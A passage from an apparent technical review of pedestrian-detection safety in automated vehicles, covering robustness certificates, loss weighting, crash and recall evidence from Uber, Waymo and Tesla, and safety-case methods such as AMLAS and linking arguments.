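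The detector may return different numbers of boxes, in different orders, for each noisy copy, so the method has to match them first. It sorts the boxes by position or confidence, and can group them by class or by region of the image. It treats a missing box as one with infinite coordinates, so a pedestrian who disappears in too many copies gets no certificate. Chiang and colleagues applied this to standard detectors such as YOLOv3. They removed most of the noise from each copy before detection, so they did not have to retrain the detectors. Lébé and colleagues consider such methods difficult to use where detection has to be fast.

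Neither kind of certificate covers ordinary fog or rain. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the coat of the pedestrian 17 metres away brightens from 0.2 to 0.37. If all 12,000 colour values in her 40 by 100 pixel box change by that much, the L2 norm of the change is about 19, or 16 times the certified radius of 1.16. Fog would also change most of the rest of the image, so the norm for the whole image would be larger. A raindrop on the lens that changes 900 pixels by a tenth of the brightness range gives a norm of 5.2, more than four times the radius.

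The radius covers all very small disturbances, but fog is a specific kind of disturbance that is very large. A useful requirement for fog would therefore specify visibility, for example that the detector must find a pedestrian 40 metres away whenever visibility is at least 100 metres. Developers could test this with increasingly dense simulated fog, but they would still need real fog to show that the simulation is good enough.

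### Making dangerous misses cost more

Ordinary training treats all examples alike. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h and a pedestrian 500 metres away, whose detection is irrelevant to emergency braking but counts as much in common metrics as that of someone directly in front of the car. Developers can correct this in training by giving nearby or vulnerable road users a larger weight *w* in the loss. For a candidate box with score *p*, where *y* is 1 if it contains a pedestrian and 0 if not, a simple version is

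$$L = -\,w\,y\,\ln p \;-\; (1-y)\,\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose 20 per cent of the candidates that look a certain way contain a pedestrian. With *w* = 1, the loss is lowest when the network scores them 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 removes them. With *w* = 4, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.5, so they just pass. For any *w*, a candidate passes this threshold if its true probability of containing a pedestrian is at least 1/(1 + *w*).

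A weight can therefore reduce misses just by acting like a lower threshold, with the same increase in false alarms. It also makes the scores too high to use as probabilities. The weight is better than a lower threshold only if the network learns features that help it distinguish nearby pedestrians from the background. To test this, developers would have to compare weighted and unweighted detectors at the same number of false alarms.

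Abrecht and colleagues describe how training can account for the severity of errors, either by weighting the loss or by showing the network severe cases more often. For example, they consider mistaking a person for road more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Sämann and colleagues suggest emphasising pedestrians along the car's path, and note that the class weights with the best benchmark scores are not necessarily the safest. Both papers argue for weighting, but neither measures its effect.

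The closest experiment is by Liao and colleagues, who trained a 3D detector with a safety score. That score depends only on where a box lies relative to its object, so a better score does not show that weighting would lead to fewer missed pedestrians.

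## What crashes, recalls and fleet records show

Tests on stored images cannot show whether a measure prevents crashes, so evidence of that has to come from the road. Investigators can sometimes trace a crash to particular wrong outputs, and fleet records can show whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. But public records of the cases below do not include the perception system's failure rate before and after a remedy.

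### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the approach from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels and paths that the system assigned to her:

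| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
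| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the pedestrian when the car was still about 110 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash, but it made errors in labelling her and predicting her path. The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. With each new label, it therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

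The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

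With those braking limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact could have reduced the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h, if the brakes had reached the system's maximum of 7 m/s² at once. The delay, which was meant to filter out false alarms, used up most of the time left after the late path prediction.

Redundant sensors did not help, because radar, lidar and cameras all fed the same tracking software. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could have provided a separate safeguard, but Uber had deactivated them. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

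After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as allowed even if a collision is unavoidable. It also made the Volvo systems available during automated driving. The NTSB concluded that restoring them reduced the risk, but there are no published figures for how often the system wrongly predicted a pedestrian's path before or after these changes.

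### A towed vehicle, a pole, and chains

Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has recalled its driverless software several times. For each recall, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and updates its own vehicles.

| Problem | Vehicles | Corrected software released | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of a towed vehicle's movement | 444 | December 2023 | February 2024 |
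| Failure to avoid a pole | 672 | May 2024, map in June | June 2024 |
| Collisions with chains and gates | 1,212 | November 2024 | May 2025 |

Waymo recalled its driving software after two collisions with a towed vehicle. The company says it informed NHTSA of the collisions on 15 December 2023 (Waymo, 2024). The public summary, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024), attributes the risk to inaccurate prediction of the towed vehicle's movement. A towed vehicle does not steer itself, so a prediction that suits an ordinary car may be wrong for it. Better detection alone would not correct that error. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists every software version before the 20 December 2023 release as affected.

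On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) has only the letters "NR" under "description of the cause". According to The Robot Report, the software had assigned the pole a low damage score, and the map lacked the hard edge of the roadway. The software had apparently detected the pole. If so, a detector with fewer misses would not have prevented the crash.

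Safe Autonomy (2024), a blog on automated vehicle safety, suggests that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble and that the pullover manoeuvre exposed the weakness. A test of the same detector in the same alley might therefore have missed the weakness.

Waymo's remedy improved the software's response to poles and similar permanent objects, and added a hard road edge to the map between such objects and the driveable area (WTOP, 2024). All affected vehicles had the remedy by 6 June (NHTSA, 2024). If no car hits a pole afterwards, the improved response may be the reason, or the map may be keeping cars away from poles that the software would still respond to wrongly.

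The one-sentence description of the problem in *Software may cause vehicle to hit roadway barrier* (2025) does not specify whether the detector missed the barriers or the planner classified them as passable. The first error calls for better detection, and the second for a different rule in the planner. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) was filed six months after the corrected software came out, so anyone comparing crashes before and after the filing would count half a year of driving with the corrected software as "before".

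### School buses and closed lanes

The closest thing to public before-and-after evidence comes from a remedy that may have failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. These cars had responded to the bus, so the error came after the initial detection. Waymo finished updating the fleet in November 2025. A year later, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had occurred after it.

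That count is not a failure rate because it isn't adjusted for how much the cars drove. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and the fleet drove another 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, about half of all its driverless miles up to November 2026 came after the update. About half the incidents could therefore have come after the update even if it changed nothing. An effective update should have left few, unless people had also become much better at spotting and reporting violations. To settle whether the update worked, NHTSA would need the number of stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it.

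In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Some cars had driven past signs announcing a closed ramp (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer, but between 1 October and 9 November its cars were involved in eleven more incidents with closed freeway lanes, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

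California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo had not finished a software fix as of 20 November. For now, the company is relying on restricting the conditions in which the cars operate.

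Another recall filed the same day followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies, a robotaxi stopped when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Like Uber's car, it failed to act on information it already had. A per-image miss rate would not count this error, because the detector is correct to report no officer while the officer is hidden. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November, again without publishing a failure rate.

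### A monitor that warned too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from the system and relying on cameras alone, and it introduced software to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA has been investigating this runtime monitor since October 2024.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. The poor visibility had several causes, including sun glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the monitor meant to catch perception failures did not detect the poor visibility, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In the additional crashes that Tesla's responses revealed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The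 perception system and its monitor thus had trouble in the same conditions, as also happened with the runway monitor under heavy noise.

Tesla began work on an improved monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected 3 of the 9 crashes. Even if it would have prevented all three, a sample of nine is compatible with a true prevention rate anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. The figure also leaves out false alarms.

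On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, the agency was still asking Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It has not concluded that radar would have prevented the crashes.

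The letter also requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, but without separating foggy miles from clear ones, so the answer alone would not give a crash rate for poor visibility. Tesla had told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some relevant crashes may have gone unreported.

The investigation was still under way in October 2026 and covered about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). It also describes a newer crash, on 13 October, in which a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of California freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so nobody can yet attribute the crash to a perception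 failure.

### 271 million driverless miles

The largest comparison between a driverless fleet and human drivers comes from Waymo itself. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The expected numbers below are the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts include crashes the Waymo car did not cause.

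| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury in a collision at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 88 | 169 | −48% |

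Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers by dividing police-reported crashes by the miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city.

The benchmark for injuries includes a correction for the roughly 32 per cent of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction but depends on only three crashes. Waymo leaves a case out of that category if it cannot obtain the police report in time, and two more cases would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 per cent.

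The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard. According to Carrier Management (2026), 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles of driving. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

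Results by city depend heavily on the benchmark. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco and a 4 per cent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash. The IIHS also used the average for the whole urban area as its benchmark, while Waymo adjusted for the fact that its cars are concentrated in places where people crash more often.

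The IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. This result is more relevant to perception than the totals are, because a car that regularly failed to detect vehicles ahead would be unlikely to achieve such a low rate. Good brakes and a generous following distance also help.

Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. In such a comparison, a crash type's share can be higher even when its rate per mile is lower, because other types have fallen further. For example, rear-end collisions make up 17 per cent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 48 per cent of Waymo's, even though Waymo has about half as many of them per mile.

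### Objections to the comparison

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for all human-driven cars, and 90 per cent less frequent than for latest-generation cars with modern driver assistance. The second comparison addresses much of an objection reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Some critics argue there that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. However, the latest-generation benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says the mileage data needed for a benchmark of attentive, sober drivers are not readily available.

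Another concern is that driverless vehicles often carry nobody, so a collision exposes fewer people to injury (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This could inflate the reduction in injury crashes, but it can hardly explain the 93 per cent fall in pedestrian injuries, since a pedestrian's risk does not depend on whether the car has passengers.

Leaving out freeways makes the comparison fair for city streets but gives no information about freeways, where human drivers in the IIHS study had 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes on freeways. A fleet can therefore have an excellent record on the roads in the comparison and a dangerous weakness elsewhere. Deaths are also too rare to compare with any confidence. At the German rate of one death per 250 million kilometres, human drivers would have had fewer than two deaths over Waymo's 437 million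 kilometres.

Philip Koopman, who also questioned Mobileye's assumption that its sensors are independent, objects that such dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, according to Infobae. Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage behind its figures to address doubts about its data, and it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals. It also says the comparison is not meant to establish that its cars are safe enough, because it makes that claim in its safety case before release. The IIHS result supports the direction of Waymo's findings but also relies on mileage that Waymo supplied.

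### Working back from crashes to the detector

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers do on the same kinds of streets, but much weaker evidence that any one measure described so far works. The cars combine several sensors with detailed maps, cautious planning and restricted operating conditions, and Waymo updated the software throughout the period. Nobody has tested one of these measures by switching it off in half the fleet and comparing crash rates.

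Crash counts do not show the detector's miss rate either. Suppose the cars in one fleet lose track of a pedestrian for a dangerously long time on 70,000 occasions, and 1 in 10,000 of these ends in a collision. In another fleet this happens on 700 occasions, and 1 in 100 ends in a collision. Both fleets record seven pedestrian crashes, although the first misses pedestrians a hundred times as often. Quiet streets or alert pedestrians may be preventing crashes in the first fleet, and its record could worsen quickly in a busier city.

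Federal reports are generally filed only after a crash, so a miss that doesn't lead to one leaves no public record. Even for crashes, the public often gets little detail. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about the deaths it identifies.

The IIHS wants a national system for reporting crashes and mileage, partly because reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Such a system would make it possible to compare companies. To evaluate a remedy for perception failures, engineers would also need to know how often vehicles encountered the relevant situations, such as stopped school buses or pedestrians in fog, and how often the system failed in them, including when nobody was hurt.

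## Combining the evidence in one safety argument

Crash records, experiments, statistical guarantees and proofs each leave out something developers need to know before they release a vehicle. Developers therefore combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Combining error rates takes only simple arithmetic, but it is much harder to show that the rates hold on the road and that different measures catch different errors.

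According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator sets goals, and the company chooses how to meet them and must justify its choice.

### Four categories of evidence

A proof that an enlarged box covers a pedestrian assumes a minimum IoU, which nobody can prove for new streets. A conformal guarantee limits the average failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and a fleet's low crash rate does not show how often its detectors miss people. Burton argues that each kind of evidence has to support assumptions behind the others, and sorts the evidence into four categories. The table applies these categories to the example of the woman in the dark coat.

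| Category | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | The detector misses 2% of pedestrians in a test | Whether the test resembles real driving |
| Specific weaknesses | Its miss rate for half-hidden people at dusk | Which other weaknesses it has |
| Effect of design-time measures | Its miss rate before and after training on more dusk images | Whether the gain carries over to new streets |
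| Effect of operation-time measures | The share of its misses that a comparison with radar catches | Whether the radar fails in the same conditions |

A measured failure rate is the most direct evidence, but a lower permitted rate requires a more exact measurement. Burton calls for test inputs that both represent the operating domain and are likely to reveal failures. These aims can conflict, because a test set full of difficult dusk scenes overstates the failure rate unless developers reweight it.

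Tests for specific weaknesses help explain the failures. Engineers can check whether errors come in long runs, which conditions trigger them and how large a disturbance the network tolerates. They can also use heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced an output. Burton notes that such inspections of the network may not measure anything that leads to errors, although they can increase confidence in other evidence.

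Design-time measures need a before-and-after comparison, since a record of adding dusk images does not show that the detector misses fewer people. For operation-time measures, Burton asks for the diagnostic coverage of each class of error separately, because a filter that removes nearly all false alarms may not catch any missed detections. Developers repeat the whole cycle until the argument is convincing, or restrict what the system has to do.

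### From test targets to the acceptance criterion

Burton also states the argument formally. For each property *k*, such as the detection of half-hidden pedestrians, developers choose test inputs *S*ₖ and set two targets. The test result *E*ₖ has to reach a validation target *VT*ₖ. The share of the remaining errors that operation-time measures catch, *OT*ₖ, has to reach a required diagnostic coverage *DC*ₖ. If *M* is the model and *λ* the failure rate of the whole perception system, the argument is

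$$\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n}\Big(E_k(S_k,M)\geq VT_k \;\wedge\; OT_k(S_k,M)\geq DC_k\Big)\;\Rightarrow_{\text{ind}}\;1-\lambda\geq AC$$

The left side means that every property meets both of its targets, and the right side is the acceptance criterion. The arrow marked "ind" stands for an inductive inference, so the conclusion can be false even if the system meets every target. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible. The argument that Cheng's group checked with a theorem prover had no inductive step, but only because one of its premises was too strong to be true.

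Arithmetic alone can rule out some sets of targets. If the detector has to find 98 per cent of pedestrians and a monitor has to catch 90 per cent of the misses, the system can meet both targets and still miss 0.2 per cent of pedestrians. That is 20 times the 0.01 per cent permitted by an acceptance criterion of 0.9999, even if both figures hold exactly on the road.

To narrow the gap, developers have to show that the property they measure is related to dangerous failures. For example, a detector can meet its target for robustness to pixel noise and still miss people at dusk. Meeting the target is stronger evidence of safety if, among ten versions of the detector, the more robust ones also miss fewer pedestrians on recorded drives. Burton also requires evidence that the test method measures the property accurately. A narrower operating domain also helps, because the test inputs then have to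 represent fewer conditions.

### A budget for the remaining errors

Suppose a car encounters 100,000 pedestrians and its detector misses 2 per cent of them, or 2,000. A comparison with radar catches 90 per cent of these misses, which leaves 200, or 0.2 per cent. The developers then add a monitor that also catches 90 per cent of the detector's misses. The number left depends on which ones it catches:

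| What the monitor catches of the 200 misses that the radar comparison overlooks | Pedestrians still missed | Share of all pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0 | 0% |
| 90%, because the two measures catch errors independently | 20 | 0.02% |
| Half of them | 100 | 0.1% |
| None, because both measures catch the same errors | 200 | 0.2% |

All four rows are compatible with a coverage of 90 per cent for each measure. The general formula is

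$$r = m\,(1-c_1)\,(1-c_{2|1})$$

where *m* is the detector's miss rate, *c*₁ is the coverage of the first measure, and *c*₂|₁ is the share of the errors overlooked by the first measure that the second one catches. Developers can only measure this last value on errors that got past the first measure. In the example, they need 100,000 labelled pedestrians to obtain 200 such errors. As with redundant sensors, a little correlation can remove most of the calculated benefit.

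An acceptance criterion of 0.9999 allows 10 missed pedestrians in 100,000. Even two independent measures leave 20. To meet the criterion, the monitor would have to catch 190 of the 200 misses that remain without it, or 95 per cent.

Coverage figures are often uncertain too. If a measure catches 45 of 50 misses in a test, its true coverage could be between 78 and 97 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A miss rate of 2 per cent would then fall to between 0.07 and 0.44 per cent with this measure alone.

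Catching an error also doesn't guarantee a safe reaction. If the car slows down in time after only 95 per cent of the radar warnings, the radar check prevents 85.5 per cent of the dangerous misses instead of 90, leaving a dangerous miss rate of 0.29 per cent. All rates in the budget have to use the same unit, so a miss rate per image cannot go directly into a budget calculated per pedestrian.

### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

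The budget covers only doubts that developers can express as error rates. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) looks for the remaining doubts by examining three kinds of assertion in a safety argument: context, evidence and inferences. One example is the claim that a monitor for unfamiliar inputs makes a pedestrian detector safe enough.

- **Context:** the developers must define which inputs are unfamiliar. This is difficult if they cannot fully describe what pedestrians and their surroundings look like.
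- **Evidence:** they must measure how well the monitor works, but unfamiliar inputs are rare and it is hard to tell which failures they cause. Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests, including some with synthetic images.
- **Inference:** they must show that unfamiliar inputs cause a substantial share of the dangerous errors. Otherwise even an excellent monitor barely reduces the failure rate.

The doubt about inference is serious. The example based on Guérin's classifier showed that even a perfect novelty detector can miss most errors if new objects are rare.

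Burton and Herd then grade each doubt on a four-level scale that Dow published in 2012. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 test pedestrians. The first level covers chance, since some drives will have more misses than others even if the true rate is 2 per cent. The second covers the precision of the estimate, since the true rate could be between about 1.2 and 3.1 per cent. The third covers whether the evidence is complete, for example whether the test included people in wheelchairs. The fourth covers the possibility that the developers do not know which features of people or streets matter.

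A larger test of the same kind narrows the range of 1.2 to 3.1 per cent but does not address the missing wheelchairs. Burton and Herd therefore also propose changing the task. If nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, the system could be required to detect every obstacle, human or not. They consider a convincing safety argument for a complex system more achievable if developers acknowledge these uncertainties and restrict where the system operates.

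### AMLAS and the stop sign

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Engineers use it to build the safety argument for a machine-learning component while they develop the component. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template that engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

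Their running example is a detector for stop signs. An analysis of the vehicle leads to these requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign in the correct location in 95 per cent of frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path.
- It may report a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1 per cent of frames.
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

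In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues translate all of this into one number, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard accuracy score for detectors combines misses, false alarms and the overlap between predicted and true boxes. The detector has to meet this threshold in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

The translation can fail. For example, a detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, but it misses twice as many signs as the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to show that the chosen score satisfies all the original requirements, which would reveal this problem. A detector can also meet the 95 per cent figure and still miss one sign in 20 in every frame, if every sign is in view for the same time.

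The later stages are good at exposing ordinary mistakes. In the example, the car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not have. They also find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones and then need evidence that these resemble real rain. In the verification stage, engineers test the model on separate, deliberately difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Before deployment, they repeat the tests on the car's own computer, because its software stores the network's weights less precisely, which may make the detector less accurate.

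Paterson and colleagues leave important questions open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. They also say AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the safety of the whole system.

### From missed frames to crashes

AMLAS starts from requirements that somebody has already derived for the vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show how to connect a detector's errors to the vehicle's crash risk. Their *linking argument* adds up the risk from each dangerous situation *i*:

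$$P(\text{crash caused by misperception}) \;\leq\; \gamma_{\text{res}}+\sum_i e_i\,m_i\,c_i$$

Here *e* is how often the situation occurs, *m* is the probability of a dangerous sequence of perception errors in it, and *c* is the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash. The remaining term, *γ*res, covers unlisted situations. To estimate it, the researchers suggest starting from a list of crash types that accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States. The other 0.6 per cent could be a basis for the estimate, but only if automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers.

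Salay and colleagues work through one situation, in which a car has to brake for a stopped car ahead. The detector, PointPillars, processes 10 lidar frames a second.

1. The tracking software forgets the stopped car after nine missed frames in a row. In the worst case, an interruption of braking for 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, can cause a collision. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames.
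2. On KITTI's road scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the researchers raise these rates to 6.7 and 11.0 per cent.
3. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 is about 0.00001 in ordinary scenes and 0.002 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, this comes to about 0.0001 per approach.
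4. The researchers assume a stopped car at every intersection, an intersection every 500 metres, and a crash whenever 14 frames are missed. The upper limit is then 0.00000022 crashes per frame.

That number applies to only a tenth of a second, so it allows one crash every 126 hours of driving, or about every 5,000 kilometres at the car's top speed of 40 km/h. The true rate could be far lower because several of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Still, the calculation falls far short of showing that the detector is safe enough.

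More data would be most useful for crowded scenes. They account for 89 per cent of the limit because the test contained only 67 crowded frames, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. If the miss rate had been the same 4.5 per cent over 1,479 crowded frames, the overall limit would be about one-ninth as high, with no change to the detector.

The assumption that misses are independent is a bigger problem. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it suits typical cars but not unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. If the detector never recognises one in every 1,000 stopped cars, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at least 0.001 per approach, ten times the calculated limit. Further testing on ordinary cars would lower the calculated limit without making it more correct. The researchers propose separate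 formulas for typical and unusual cars.

Every step from the measured rates to the crash risk is deductive, so only the inputs, such as the miss rates and the assumption of independence, rest on induction. This makes the argument easier to check than one that infers safety directly from test results, because a critic can replace one input and recalculate the risk.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues place AMLAS within a larger structure called the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. The top-level argument is ethical and covers who benefits from the system, who bears its risks and whether the trade-offs are fair. The argument below it covers the whole system, including its behaviour outside its intended operating conditions. Separate arguments cover the AI models, with AMLAS for models built for one purpose and another template for general-purpose models.

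For a car, two issues need arguments beyond AMLAS. The ethical argument would have to address pedestrians, who share the risk of a missed detection without being customers. The system argument would cover what happens when fog sets in during a drive and the car can no longer rely on its camera.

Habli and colleagues want engineers to be able to trace a harm to a detail of the model's training. Their example is a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can injure a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians. The developers added a penalty for such changes to the training and changed the model's inputs, and the share fell to 8 per cent. The safety argument connects the hazard to the change in training and its measured effect. A pedestrian detector would need a similar link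 between a dangerous kind of miss and the training meant to prevent it.

The BIG argument does not make the underlying measurements any more certain. Habli and colleagues focus on its structure and call for case studies of real AI systems.

### Proxy metrics, false precision and selected evidence

A model can score higher on accuracy without causing less harm, because common scores count distant objects as much as near ones. Salay and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only errors that can contribute to a particular hazard, such as missing the car directly ahead. This requires a separate test set for each hazard and condition, and some of these sets will be very small, like the set of 67 crowded frames.

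False precision is another common weakness. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument that a drone is safe to fly because forecast gusts are 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18. Forecasts are not accurate to 0.1 metres per second. Scores for confidence in a whole argument are even more sensitive to small errors. If an argument needs ten independent premises and engineers are 99 per cent confident in each, their combined confidence is about 90 per cent. At 95 per cent for each premise, it falls to about 60 per cent. Few people could say whether their confidence in the accuracy of a set of labels is 95 or 99 per cent.

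Burton and Herd similarly object that such scores need reliable values for every part of the argument and usually depend on subjective judgement. They favour combining statistical evidence with qualitative argument. This avoids a misleading total, but experts still have to decide whether the whole argument is strong enough.

Developers can also unintentionally select evidence that supports their claim. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors that all truly miss 5 per cent of stop signs and make their errors independently. If each is tested on 1,000 signs, the best will typically miss only about 3.7 per cent, by chance. If the team reports that result, it will understate the detector's true miss rate. AMLAS reduces this problem by keeping the data for the final verification separate from the data used to choose a model.

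A more general defence is to search for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim in the argument might be false. For example, the claim that an enlarged box covers a pedestrian might be false if the label used to calibrate it left out her arm. Gohar and colleagues sorted defeaters from published safety arguments into seven broad categories. Their examples include ignored counter-evidence, inadequate metrics and conditions that drift away from the data. Reviewers can use the taxonomy as a checklist, although it is based on only six safety arguments in ten papers.

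The same group's later paper, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), proposes a standard record for each defeater, including who found the problem and how, where it applies, what the developers did about it and what risk remains. The record also preserves objections that the developers rejected, so that an auditor can reconsider them. Without such records, a company can more easily game an audit and project false confidence. But a card only helps if somebody raises the objection, and a developer can still leave out an unfavourable test.

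### When the model or the world changes

A safety argument applies to a particular model in a particular environment. Retraining can fix one weakness and create another. For example, training on simulated fog improved a detector's results in that fog but made it less accurate on clear images. Burton and Herd therefore require developers to show that an update does not unacceptably weaken any other property.

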